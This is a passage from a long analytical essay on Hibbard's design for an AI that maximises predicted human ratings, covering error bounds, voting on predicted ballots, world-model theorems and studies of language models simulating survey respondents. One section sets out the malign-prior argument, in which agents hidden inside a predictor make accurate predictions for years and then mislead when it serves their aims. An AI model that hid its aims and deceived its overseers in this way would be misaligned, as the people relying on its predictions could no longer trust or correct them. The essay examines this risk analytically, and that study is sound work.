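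The required accuracy also depends on how steep f is. If f is the square root, predicting 0.01 for someone whose true rating is 0 adds 0.1 to that person's contribution, while predicting 0.82 for a true rating of 0.81 adds less than 0.006. The square root doesn't meet Hibbard's conditions, because its slope at 0 is infinite and he requires a function that is twice differentiable from 0 to 1. The function log(1 + 9r) ÷ log 10 has a similar shape but a slope of at most 3.9. A bias of 0.0025 in everyone's rating can then change a future's utility by about 0.01, so the predicted ratings may have to be four times as accurate as the utility.

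### Voting with predicted ballots

Predicted opinions can be combined by voting as well as by averaging ratings. In "virtual democracy", a computer learns a model of each voter, predicts how that voter would rank the options, and applies a voting rule to the predicted ballots. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which rules would give the same result on predicted ballots as on the voters' true ones.

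The question came from a system the researchers were building for a non-profit organisation that must decide which food pantry or housing authority receives each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each compared about 100 pairs of possible recipients. The models trained on these comparisons predicted about 90 per cent of comparisons correctly.

Kahng and colleagues assume that each voter has a true ranking of the options and that the predicted ranking is a random distortion of it, called Mallows noise. Each pair of options in the wrong order multiplies the prediction's probability by a constant factor below 1. If the factor is 0.5, a ranking with one wrong pair is half as probable as the true ranking, and one with two wrong pairs is a quarter as probable. Options next to each other in the true ranking therefore swap places fairly often, while options far apart rarely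 do. They also assume that the errors for different voters are independent.

Under this assumption, a voting rule called the Borda count withstands the errors well. With ten options, it gives nine points for first place, eight for second, and so on down to zero. Kahng and colleagues prove that if one option leads another by enough on the true ballots, the chance that the predicted ballots reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The required lead depends on how noisy the predictions are. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, they saw no reversals at the lowest noise levels, and at higher levels reversals quickly became rarer as the lead grew.

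They also prove that this protection is missing from a large family of rules, which rank one option above another whenever most voters prefer it, provided the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 100 voters rank ten options. A park is first and a library second on 55 ballots, while the library is first and the park last on the other 45. Most voters prefer the park, but the model easily confuses the two on the 55 ballots, where they are next to each other. It almost never confuses them on the other 45, where they are at opposite ends. If the model swaps them on six of the 55 ballots, the library wins by 51 to 49. With more voters and the same proportions of ballots and errors, the wrong result becomes more certain.

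On the true ballots, the Borda count gives the library 845 points and the park 495, so the library wins by a wide margin whether or not the model makes those mistakes. In this research, a rule is robust if it picks the same winner from the predicted ballots as from the true ones. That robustness doesn't support using the Borda count if you think the park should win because most people prefer it. The proof also assumes that the model's errors are independent. If the model ranks the library too high for everyone, neither the Borda count nor Hibbard's average corrects the error.

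Later work has tested ballots predicted by language models, with whatever errors the models make. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, used language models to stand in for voters in American elections and in Aarau, a Swiss town where residents voted on how to spend part of the public budget. They compared the models' choices with the voters' choices pair by pair. In the real Aarau vote, consistency was only about 6 per cent for individual ballots but far higher for the winning projects, so many of the individual errors cancelled out.

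How well the errors cancelled depended on the voting rule. One rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Another, the method of equal shares, divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Equal shares and a similar proportional rule reached an average consistency of 69.9 per cent, 31.6 per cent higher than the popularity rule. Part of that advantage arose because equal shares tends to fund more projects, but it was still 22.8 per cent ahead when Majumdar and colleagues counted the same number of winners. The language models are old (GPT-4o Mini did best), and funding a list of projects is easier than choosing a single future, since one wrong project leaves the rest of the list intact. Still, the popularity rule adds up support much as Hibbard's average does, and the errors affected it most.

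*Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) considers voters who rank the candidates and also receive a prediction of which candidate would be best for everyone. Rankings don't show how strongly people feel, so with rankings alone even the best voting rule can elect a candidate much worse than the best one. The paper proves that any rule that does substantially better when the prediction is right can do arbitrarily badly when it is wrong. In the example behind the proof, every voter ranks the predicted candidate second, and the ballots don't show whether voters consider that candidate almost as good as their first choice or completely worthless. If Hibbard's agent announced only which future it had found best, residents would face the same problem when combining its advice with their own vote.

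### Errors over many steps

Hibbard's agent chooses a long sequence of actions, so it has to add up predicted utilities over many steps. Suppose first that it predicts events perfectly but its utilities are wrong by up to ε. With a discount factor of γ, the error in the value of a plan is at most ε + γε + γ²ε and so on, which adds up to ε ÷ (1 − γ). The agent might overrate the plan it picks by this much and underrate the best plan by the same amount. The regret, meaning how much worse its choice is than the best one, is therefore at most

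2ε ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a plan that earns the maximum utility of 1 at every step is worth 100. If every utility is within 0.01 of the truth, the agent misjudges a plan's value by at most 1 and loses at most 2 out of 100. This is equivalent to losing 0.02 at each step, so errors in the utilities don't become relatively worse over a longer horizon.

Errors in predicting events do. Let τ be the largest share of the probability that the model puts on the wrong next event at any step. Even with perfect utilities, the value of a plan can then be wrong by up to

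γτ ÷ (1 − γ)²

If τ is 0.001, the limit is 9.9 out of 100, and the regret can be twice that, 19.8. An error a tenth as large as the one in the utilities can therefore cause almost ten times as much regret. A wrong rating affects one step, but if the model wrongly predicts how the city will change, every later rating is for a situation that won't occur.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this result the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that it overstates the danger, and found the exact limit:

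1 ÷ (1 − γ) − (1 − ε) ÷ (1 − γ(1 − τ))

To show that no smaller limit would hold, the paper uses an example with two states, which is easy to apply to the city. Suppose each step is a month, and a bus network would earn a utility of 1 every month for ever, so its value is 100. The model wrongly gives it a 0.1 per cent chance each month of collapsing for good, after which it would earn 0. The model therefore values the network at 91. The standard formula adds another 0.1 per cent of misplaced probability every month, even though a network that has already collapsed can't collapse again. Over a long enough period, the total exceeds 100 per cent.

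The difference is small in this example but grows as γ approaches 1. With τ still at 0.001 and no error in the utilities, the largest possible errors in a plan's value are:

| γ | Highest possible value | Standard limit | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 (0.9%) | 0.09 (0.9%) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 (9.9%) | 9.0 (9.0%) |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 (99.9%) | 500 (50%) |

Hibbard wants γ close to 1, but the table shows that small errors then add up to large ones. At γ = 0.999, an agent that misplaces a thousandth of the probability at each step can be wrong by half of the total utility at stake. At γ = 0.99, keeping the regret from misplaced probability below 1 out of 100 requires a τ of about 0.00005 (1 in 20,000). Keeping the regret from errors in the utilities below the same level requires an ε of 0.005.

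*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the simulation lemma that errors in the reward function matter less than errors in predicting events. This holds when the two errors are the same size, but in Hibbard's design they may not be. A bias of 0.05 in the utilities can shift a plan's value by 5 out of 100, more than half the shift that τ = 0.001 can cause. The same program predicts both the traffic and the residents' opinions of it, so a mistake about how residents think can affect the calculation twice, by changing both what the agent expects them to do and how it expects them to rate the result.

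### Why a good average score is not enough

These limits hold only if every utility is within ε and every prediction of the next event is within τ, but tests of predictors usually report an average error. Suppose the designers test a model on 10,000 futures and find an average error of 0.01. If the model is wrong by 0.01 on each future, an agent choosing one of them loses at most 0.02. But the average is also 0.01 if the model is exactly right on 9,900 futures and wrong by 1 on the other 100. It could then rate a future 1 when it should be 0, and the agent could choose that future.

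Real predictors have such a weak spot too, though a less extreme one. For the best model that Bang and colleagues tested, the worst tenth of the questions produced half of the total squared error, so the typical error on those questions was three times that on the rest. A pollster who publishes hundreds of results can tolerate this because most of them will be good. An agent that acts on a single prediction might be relying on one of the bad ones, and the risk is greater than one in ten if its search tends to pick futures that the model overrates.

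A worst-case limit, by contrast, can be far too pessimistic, because it allows for the model making its largest error at every step, always in the most harmful direction. In the bus network example, the imaginary collapse is permanent, but a real city that the model misjudged one month might return to the predicted course the next. An agent could easily exceed τ = 0.001 and still choose well.

A second version of the simulation lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* lies between these extremes. It splits the error in a plan's value into the model's error on the kind of behaviour that produced its training data and a second part that depends on how far the plan departs from that behaviour. An average score helps estimate only the first part. The surrogates in Hibbard's design only talk to people, but the acting agent may rebuild a whole city's roads. The designers would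 need to know how wrong the model is about the futures the agent is likely to bring about, and the surrogates' conversations contain no examples of real residents living in those futures.

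## Does predicting the world well mean predicting people's judgements well?

An agent that runs a city needs an accurate world model, because its plans will fail without one. Residents are part of the city, so the model has to cover them too. If this is right, any agent capable enough to run a city will also be good at predicting residents' answers, and its designers can rely on general progress in AI to provide that ability.

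Hibbard relies on a version of this argument. He assumes that advanced AI systems will predict outcomes better than people do, and writes in his book that as computing power grows, and as people and AI interact for longer, computation can approximate human values "to an arbitrary degree of accuracy". He supports this with analogies to machine translation and long-married couples, but in both cases somebody notices the mistakes. Readers complain about a bad translation, and when people finish their partners' sentences wrongly, their partners correct them. A simulated respondent's rating of a future that never comes about gets no such correction.

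### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the first step of the argument for environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees the current state. Each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the depot, then charge the battery", or a choice between several sequences.

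The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Here δ measures regret. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then work out the probability P of any transition between states, with an error of at most

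√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives a method for inferring probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose a bus's request for a green light works 30 per cent of the time, and a robot driver will make the request 100 times. The observer lets the driver choose between two goals, getting the green light more than r times or getting it at most r times. The driver has to commit to one with its first action, say by leaving the depot through the left or right gate. The observer repeats the offer with different values of r. When r is 0, a good driver chooses "more than r". It switches to "at most r" when r reaches about 30, because 30 is the median number of green lights. The observer can then infer that the probability is about 0.3 without examining the driver's internal workings. A less capable driver might switch a little early or late, so the possible error in the estimate depends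 on δ.

With 100 sub-goals and δ = 0.1, the error limit is 0.075 for an event with an even chance. For an event with a probability of 0.01, it is 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard and know almost nothing about rare events. The guarantee is also weak compared with the accuracy that long plans may need. In the earlier calculation with γ = 0.99, keeping regret low required the model to misplace no more than about 0.00005 of the probability at each step. For an event with an even chance and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees this accuracy only if the agent can handle goals with more than 200 million sub-goals. For a perfect agent, about 20,000 sub-goals would be enough, because its error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of sub-goals. Real agents may be more accurate than either guarantee requires.

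Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to have learned any of this. To get a green light at the next step, a driver only has to know that asking is more likely to work than not asking, not that it works 30 per cent of the time.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make more capable agents. As the agents became able to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ √n, as in the theorem. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average, though not necessarily on every transition.

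### Agents that guess, and agents that can't see everything

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that act partly at random, the new proof requires δ to be below one half. An agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin whenever it faced two ways to succeed, so its choices would reveal nothing about its world model. The limit on the error is also looser. With 201 sub-goals, δ = 0.1 and an outcome that has an even chance of happening, the limit is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 in the original theorem. Cifuentes also shows that the observer can recover the model using only goals that offer two sequences of sub-goals, whereas the original proof used goals with a huge number of alternatives.

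The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded driver who wandered at random would still eventually pass the junction 100 times. The driver needs knowledge only for the first action, choosing between "more than r" and "at most r". To choose well, the driver must know how often the request works.

This is possible because the goals concern the real state of the world, so the driver can achieve one without finding out that it has, and because there is no penalty for taking a very long time. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, and may fail if the agent prefers to finish sooner. Hibbard's agent does prefer earlier results, because it discounts the future.

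Residents' opinions are latent variables, which the agent can't observe directly. An agent whose goal is to keep complaints below 100 a month has to predict complaints, but it may not need to know the opinions of residents who never complain. Hibbard's agent does take account of their opinions, but only as its own model represents them. If the model is wrong about the real residents, the agent can still score highly by its own calculation.

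### Are people's ratings covered?

In principle, a person's answer is a transition like any other. Suppose a resident is looking at the second year of the congestion charge, the agent asks her for a rating, and she says 0.7. To recover the probability of that answer, the observer would have to give the agent goals about it, such as hearing 0.7 more than r times in 100 attempts. The theorem assumes that the agent would do well at such goals. Excellence at running buses doesn't show that an agent can predict ratings of imagined futures, so it doesn't show that the agent meets this assumption. For ratings, then, the theorem assumes much of what the hopeful argument was meant to establish.

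The other assumptions fit people poorly too. Once a person has heard a question, they can't hear it for the first time again, so the agent can't return to the same state 100 times. The probabilities also change, as they did in Stockholm, where opinion on the congestion charge reversed within a few years.

Some human judgements do matter to a capable agent's practical goals. An agent trying to introduce a charge may need to know which residents would vote against it, which shopkeepers would go to court, and what concession would satisfy them. An agent that predicts this well has learned a lot about how people think, and some of that knowledge should help it predict ratings. I expect it to help most with plans similar to ones people have already reacted to, and least with unfamiliar futures, which Hibbard most needs people to judge.

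The agent also gets much less feedback about ratings than about the physical world. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head trying to dry its hair. Such an error interferes with any goal the agent has. But if the agent wrongly predicts that the night nurse would be content with the wider ring road, it builds the road, traffic flows as predicted, and it calculates that the plan has succeeded. It could discover the mistake only if she later complained and it learned a new model from her complaint.

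### Two programs that fit every conversation

An agent may also be unable to tell from its history which of two models is right. Suppose one program predicts that a resident rates futures by the length of her commute, and another predicts that she rates them by the noise in her street. In everything she has discussed so far, the two went together:

| Future | Her commute | Her street | Commute program | Noise program | Her answer |
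|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bus lane | Shorter | Quieter | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lorries diverted past her house | Longer | Noisier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wider ring road | Shorter | Noisier | 0.8 | 0.3 | Never asked |

Both programs fit her answers perfectly. If the noise program is three bits longer, its prior is an eighth as large. Hibbard's learning agent keeps only the program with the highest score, so the acting agent would use 0.8 for the ring road and ignore the noise program's 0.3. An average weighted by the priors would reflect both predictions, giving (8 × 0.8 + 0.3) ÷ 9, or about 0.74. Favoring the simpler program isn't neutral either, because a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in measure of noise, the noise program might be shorter.

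More data can solve some problems of this kind. Hibbard's book describes an agent that sees two on/off variables run through a repeating cycle of seven patterns. Two such variables have only four combinations, so the agent has to infer a hidden variable that tracks the position in the cycle. Random changes occur in 1 per cent of steps, and the agent might learn a false rule that happens to fit them. Hibbard argues that the agent will almost certainly find the true model if it observes for long enough. Similarly, an agent may be able to learn a resident's unspoken opinion if that opinion affects what she says and does. But a thousand more conversations in which short commutes and quiet streets go together would not distinguish between the two programs above.

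Even Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that averages over every program, would have this limit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that, after enough observations from a sequence that some program could generate, such a predictor becomes accurate about future observations. That guarantee covers only what the predictor will observe. If nobody ever asks the resident about the ring road, her answer never appears in the sequence, so the predictor can be right about everything it observes and still be wrong about what she would have said.

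Inferring the values behind people's answers adds more uncertainty. *Training human models is an unsolved problem* points out that the more a model allows for people being lazy or biased, the more sets of values will fit the same behaviour. Hibbard avoids part of this difficulty because his formula needs only the answers.

### Asking is an intervention

The obvious remedy is to ask the resident about the ring road, but asking also draws answers from people who would otherwise have said nothing. A model that had learned only from volunteered opinions, such as the hostile newspaper comments mentioned earlier, could predict those answers badly.

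Hibbard's surrogates reduce this problem, because their conversations show the learning agent how people respond to questions. But the acting agent asks a simulated person to explore a future street and rate it. Unless the surrogates did the same with real people, the history contains no example of anyone in that position. This is a distribution shift, meaning that the cases a model has to handle differ from the cases it learned from.

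Combining their theorem with an earlier result, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose traffic jams and bad moods always occur together. An agent that pursues new goals with its usual actions can do well without knowing whether the jams cause the bad moods or the bad moods cause the jams by making people drive badly. But if someone improves people's moods by a method the agent has never seen, the agent may need to know which is the cause to predict what will happen.

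The designers could narrow the gap by having surrogates show real residents the same kind of interactive scenes and ask for the same kind of rating. If they chose the scenes at random, some would pair a short commute with a noisy street, which would distinguish the two programs. The format would then be familiar to the model, although many of the futures would still be new.

In a real survey, a person's first answer can influence her second. The agent can avoid this by starting every question from the same moment in the simulation, before the simulated person has answered anything.

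### Defining a person by a record

Hibbard asks simulated people for a fairly quick reaction. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (April 2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using a simulated person's conclusions after very long deliberation. "Indirect normativity", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI a procedure for working out what is valuable, instead of a description of it.

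The proposal begins with a detailed record of what one person sees and hears, and what she says and does in response. It defines the person as the simplest model consistent with those inputs and outputs. It then places this model in an imaginary setting with a powerful computer and plenty of time to think. The model eventually settles on a utility function, U, which the AI must maximise.

The AI doesn't have to carry out this whole process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, which criticises the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is exactly defined, but it can't feasibly be found by counting the primes one by one. Mathematicians can still estimate it closely because a theorem describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. An AI could similarly act on its best estimate of U, but there is no comparable theorem about what a person would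 conclude after deliberating.

Christiano offered the proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. His proposal and Hibbard's learning agent both depend on choosing a simple program that fits a finite record, so several objections apply to both.

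### When the simplest program isn't the person

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) described one problem a year earlier. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may consist mainly of a description of the universe, and we would learn nothing from it about the person alone.

A program that predicts a person by computing the whole universe might fail in the imaginary setting. It already computes everything she saw, so it can reproduce her behaviour without using the recorded inputs. If the program is then given inputs from a simulated room containing a powerful computer, it might ignore them and output what she did in real life on the day after the recording ended.

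Hibbard's design is less exposed because he wants a model of the whole world anyway. But the surrogates are part of that world, so a program could fit the history by working out their questions and ignoring the questions it receives as input. When the acting agent asked something new, the program might then answer a question that a surrogate would have asked. Choosing some of the surrogates' questions by lottery would help, because a program that ignored its input would have to guess those questions and would fit the answers badly unless it also simulated the lottery.

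People's complexity also makes it easier to exclude crude imitations of them. A model with a small fault in its memory or grammar would soon produce the wrong sentence, and a long record would provide strong evidence against it. Complexity doesn't help exclude programs that differ only on questions nobody has asked.

### Programs with other agents inside

A stranger objection is that the program might contain agents with aims of their own. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) starts from the fact that very short programs can produce complicated worlds. In the Game of Life, for example, a few simple rules for switching cells on and off in a grid can produce very rich patterns. Some worlds produced by short programs may contain intelligent agents. If those agents worked out that someone was using short programs to make predictions, they could simulate that person's observations and predict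 correctly for years, then make a false prediction when it served their aims. Until then, their program would look like a good, simple explanation of the evidence.

Cole Wyeth was at first sceptical of the malign prior argument. Wyeth reasoned that if the prior is a sound way to form beliefs and gives a high probability to being in someone's simulation, then perhaps we should believe it, and there is no attack to worry about. Wyeth (2025) partly gave up this position in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*.

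The best practical reply is that a limit on computing time would exclude most programs that simulate whole universes. No one can run Solomonoff induction, and an approximation could consider only programs below a certain length that finish within a certain time. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that the restricted method's total excess error is still guaranteed to be no greater than the length in bits of the best program within the limits.

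Other commenters reply that the same time limit would exclude an exact simulation of our own universe. The winning program would then be an efficient shortcut, and it might be a learning system with goals. The guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Suppose the best program is a million bits long, which is only 125 kilobytes. A predictor that gives the true answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, when the best program was certain of it, uses up about 10 of those million bits. The guarantee therefore allows about 100,000 such errors, and a program that waited for an important decision would need only one.

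I find this convincing as a criticism of the guarantee, but it is weak evidence that such a program would win. The simulated agents would have to find out which predictions mattered and reproduce the relevant observations accurately, using a program short enough to beat the ordinary explanations. Different groups of agents might also want different false predictions and cancel each other out, although Wyeth replies in the comments that their aims could overlap enough to push the predictions in the same direction.

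Hibbard's learning agent uses only the highest-scoring program, so it would rely completely on a malign program that came first and ignore one that didn't. If an agent instead averaged over programs and gave a malign one a weight of 1 per cent, that program could change a rating by at most 0.01. Hibbard's prior also penalises programs only for their length, so a short program would not be penalised for taking an enormous time to run.

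### Shortcuts and long deliberation

In practice, a predictor will use shortcuts rather than simulate a person particle by particle. To predict how someone would answer a hard question, it might infer her goals and then use its own planning ability to work out what she would conclude. If it plans well but is only fairly good at inferring goals, its predictions could look right in ordinary cases, where many goals lead to the same answer. But when predicting the result of a long deliberation, it might plan very competently for the wrong goal and attribute the conclusion to her.

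Small errors also accumulate over a long deliberation. Suppose a predictor reproduces each step of a person's reasoning correctly with a probability of 0.999, and any wrong step makes the final prediction wrong. It will predict a 20-step judgement correctly 98 per cent of the time, but a 10,000-step deliberation less than once in 20,000 attempts. These figures are too low for people who check their work, because they often reach the same conclusion by different routes, but too high if the errors are all biased in the same direction.

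A predictor doesn't seem to need a ready-made theory of human planning to predict short judgements of familiar kinds. It can learn useful regularities from examples, and people can often predict each other without knowing anything about neurons. But there are few examples of long deliberation to learn from, and none of a person thinking for centuries with a powerful computer.

Hibbard's design is easier to test because researchers can put some of his questions to real residents and compare the answers with the predictions. They can't do this for a prediction of the utility function a resident would choose after centuries of thought.

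## How well do today's AI systems predict what people will say?

Hibbard's learning agent is only theoretical, but researchers can already give a language model information about a real person, ask it how that person would answer a question, and compare the prediction with the person's own answer. Such studies now cover thousands of people, and their main results seem to conflict. In one study, simulated people reproduce survey answers almost as well as the real people reproduce their own when asked again. In another, a model given no information about a person predicts nearly as well as one given hundreds of that person's answers.

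### Simulations built from interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. Each spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

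The researchers put information about each person into a language model's prompt and asked the model to answer as that person. Sometimes it had only demographic facts such as age, race and political views. In other runs it had the interview transcript, or the transcript and the person's answers to other survey questions. It never saw the person's answer to the question it had to predict. The first runs used GPT-4o, and the team has since repeated them with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model. On the GSS, the simulations chose the same answer as the real person this often:

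| What the model knew | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| Interview and surveys | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

The figures in brackets are normalised accuracy, which adjusts for people's own inconsistency. When asked again two weeks later, participants repeated their earlier GSS answer only 79.5 per cent of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy of 72.8 per cent by that figure gives 0.92. Earlier versions of the study reported slightly different figures for GPT-4o, including 0.85 for interviews and 0.74 for demographics, and other papers still quote them.

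A normalised score can look impressive even if the model has no information about the individual. A program that predicted the most common answer in the sample for everyone would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, for a normalised score of about 0.75. The simulations based on demographics barely improve on this. The participants' own consistency is about 20 percentage points above that baseline. Simulations based on the interview close half of this gap, and those based on the interview and surveys together close two thirds.

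A normalised score of 1 means that the model predicts a person's answer as well as the person's own earlier answer does, but a model can score higher. Suppose a resident says the city spends too little on buses four times out of five, and otherwise says it spends about the right amount. If she is asked twice, her answers will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts "too little" will be right 80 per cent of the time, for a normalised score of 1.18 (0.80 / 0.68).

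### Where the accuracy comes from

Some of the predictions required little insight. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, but participants also mentioned relevant facts in passing. Claude Opus 5.5 searched the transcripts of 200 participants for answers to the remaining 150 questions and found that the average transcript stated about 10 per cent of the answers and implied another 31 per cent. For example, someone who says she has been on disability benefit for 17 years is unlikely to have a supervisor at work.

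Opinions were harder to find in the transcripts. People stated only 1 or 2 per cent of their answers about politics and morality there, and stated or implied about a quarter. The model therefore had to infer most opinions from weaker clues, as Hibbard's agent would when it asks about a new future.

A conventional statistical model trained on other participants' answers to the same GSS questions was right 72.6 per cent of the time, about as often as the best simulations. But the language model didn't need any participant's answer to the question it was predicting. This is encouraging for Hibbard's approach, because an agent that asks about thousands of imagined futures must predict answers to questions nobody has answered yet.

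The simulations were much less accurate in economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to give a stranger or contribute to a shared pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys were wrong by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been slightly better, at 0.28, and the participants' second choices differed from their first by 0.21. The model found a basis in the interviews for inferring someone's choice in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Knowing what people say about themselves may therefore not be enough to predict how they divide money between themselves and others.

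### Digital twins in new studies

Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on less familiar questions. Each twin was a language model, usually GPT-4.1, given one person's answers to more than 500 questions on subjects including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share particular news articles.

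Each prediction's score is 1 minus its distance from the person's real answer, measured as a fraction of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is one sixth of the scale and the score is 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model that knew only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. The personal data raised the correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers from about 0.15 with demographics alone to about 0.20, which is still a weak correlation.

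The averages did not make up for the weak individual predictions either. The twins' average answer typically missed the real average by about a third of a standard deviation, about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people. That is in the same range as Bang and colleagues' best model, which was equivalent to 23 people.

The task was also hard for other methods. A conventional program needed about 180 real participants' answers to each new question to match the twins' correlation. With 650 participants, its correlation was still below 0.29. Hundreds of answers about someone's personality and reasoning apparently give limited information about how they will react to an unrelated question.

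### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identified five systematic differences between the twins and their humans. Park's team later looked for similar distortions in the Claude Opus 5.5 simulations:

| Distortion | Peng and colleagues | Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to their own humans' | Simulations matched the person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% |
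| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were closer to those of a demographics-only model than to their humans' | Simulations matched the person slightly more often than the demographic prediction |
| Uneven accuracy | Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education or moderate politics | Gaps by income and education were no larger than in people's own consistency |
| Ideological lean | Twins were more favourable to technology and more trusting of people | Almost no lean towards liberal or conservative answers |
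| Excessive rationality | Twins knew more and reasoned better than their humans | Choices in the games were still too close to those that earn the most money |

The two teams asked different questions, so comparing their results doesn't give a clean measure of progress. A test for liberal or conservative bias, for instance, wouldn't detect a bias towards technology. But Park and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics alone, and those simulations matched the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and the real person only 61 per cent. A stronger model therefore still needed detailed information about a person to simulate them as an individual.

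The twins were more favourable to technology than the people they simulated. They accepted algorithmic hiring more readily and considered targeted advertising less intrusive. If the simulated residents in an AI agent's world model had the same bias, the agent would overrate futures in which software makes more of the city's decisions.

### How both results can be true

Part of the conflict comes from how researchers calculate correlations. Suppose residents rate two possible futures, a new park and a rubbish dump. Half rate the park 0.7 and half 0.9, while half rate the dump 0.1 and half 0.3. A model that predicts 0.8 for the park and 0.2 for the dump for every resident is within 0.1 of every rating. Its predictions correlate perfectly with each resident's two ratings, because every resident prefers the park. But a correlation across residents' ratings of the park alone would show that the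 model can't predict who likes the park most.

Park and colleagues' economic games show how much this choice can matter. When they compared each person's five choices with the simulated choices, the interview simulations had an average correlation of 0.48. Much of that came from predicting which games lead people to hand over more money. When they compared different people's choices within a single game, the correlation fell to 0.11, compared with 0.44 between participants' original choices and their own retest. Peng and colleagues' figure of 0.20 also compares people within a single outcome.

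Easy questions can have a similar effect on accuracy. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reconstructed a seemingly very favourable earlier evaluation of the digital twins. The twins reached 89.0 per cent of the participants' own retest accuracy, but predicting each question's average answer for every participant reached 92.6 per cent. The same method also beat the language models in the other three datasets they examined.

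The GSS result is still real despite these explanations. Park and colleagues' best simulations beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points. On GSS questions with ordered answers, their correlation across people was 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest. The calculation assumes a continuous opinion behind each answer, which usually gives higher correlations than comparing the answers directly, but 0.64 is still far above 0.20.

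The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. An interview about someone's politics, religion, family and work covers the same areas of life as the GSS, while a personality test is less relevant to whether someone would share a particular news article. The newer model helped, but GPT-4o had already done 9 points better than guessing the most common answer when it had the interviews and surveys.

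### The part of a person that the models miss

Ahn and colleagues measured how much of each person's difference from the average a model could have predicted. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. The researchers divided the variation around each question's average into three parts:

| Part of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Stable reactions to particular questions | 54.8% |
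| A stable tendency to give higher or lower answers in general | 6.4% |
| Changes between the two occasions | 38.8% |

Someone who likes jazz more than most people do, and coriander less, has two stable reactions of the first kind. The twins recovered about a tenth of this part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. Most of what the twins missed was therefore stable rather than a result of people being inconsistent. For a new question, however, there is no earlier answer to reveal this stable part.

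More personal information improved the predictions but did not bring them close to this level. In the data from the 19 new studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 per cent of the variation around the averages with no personal information, 2.2 per cent with demographics, and 4.4 per cent with the full record. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. A simple statistical method explained 9 per cent, so the records contained useful information that the language models did not use. However, the statistical method had an advantage because it could also learn from other people's answers to the same question.

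The twins did better on policy questions, which is the result that matters most for Hibbard's design. On ten questions about people's own support for policies, they recovered about a quarter of the stable reactions to particular questions, compared with less than 1 per cent on 29 questions outside that task. Policy opinions may be easier to infer from political views and demographics. A city's agent would ask many questions of this kind, so the overall average may understate how well it could do. But a quarter is still low, and ten questions are too few to show how well the result would apply to other policies.

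### Evidence from ordinary records

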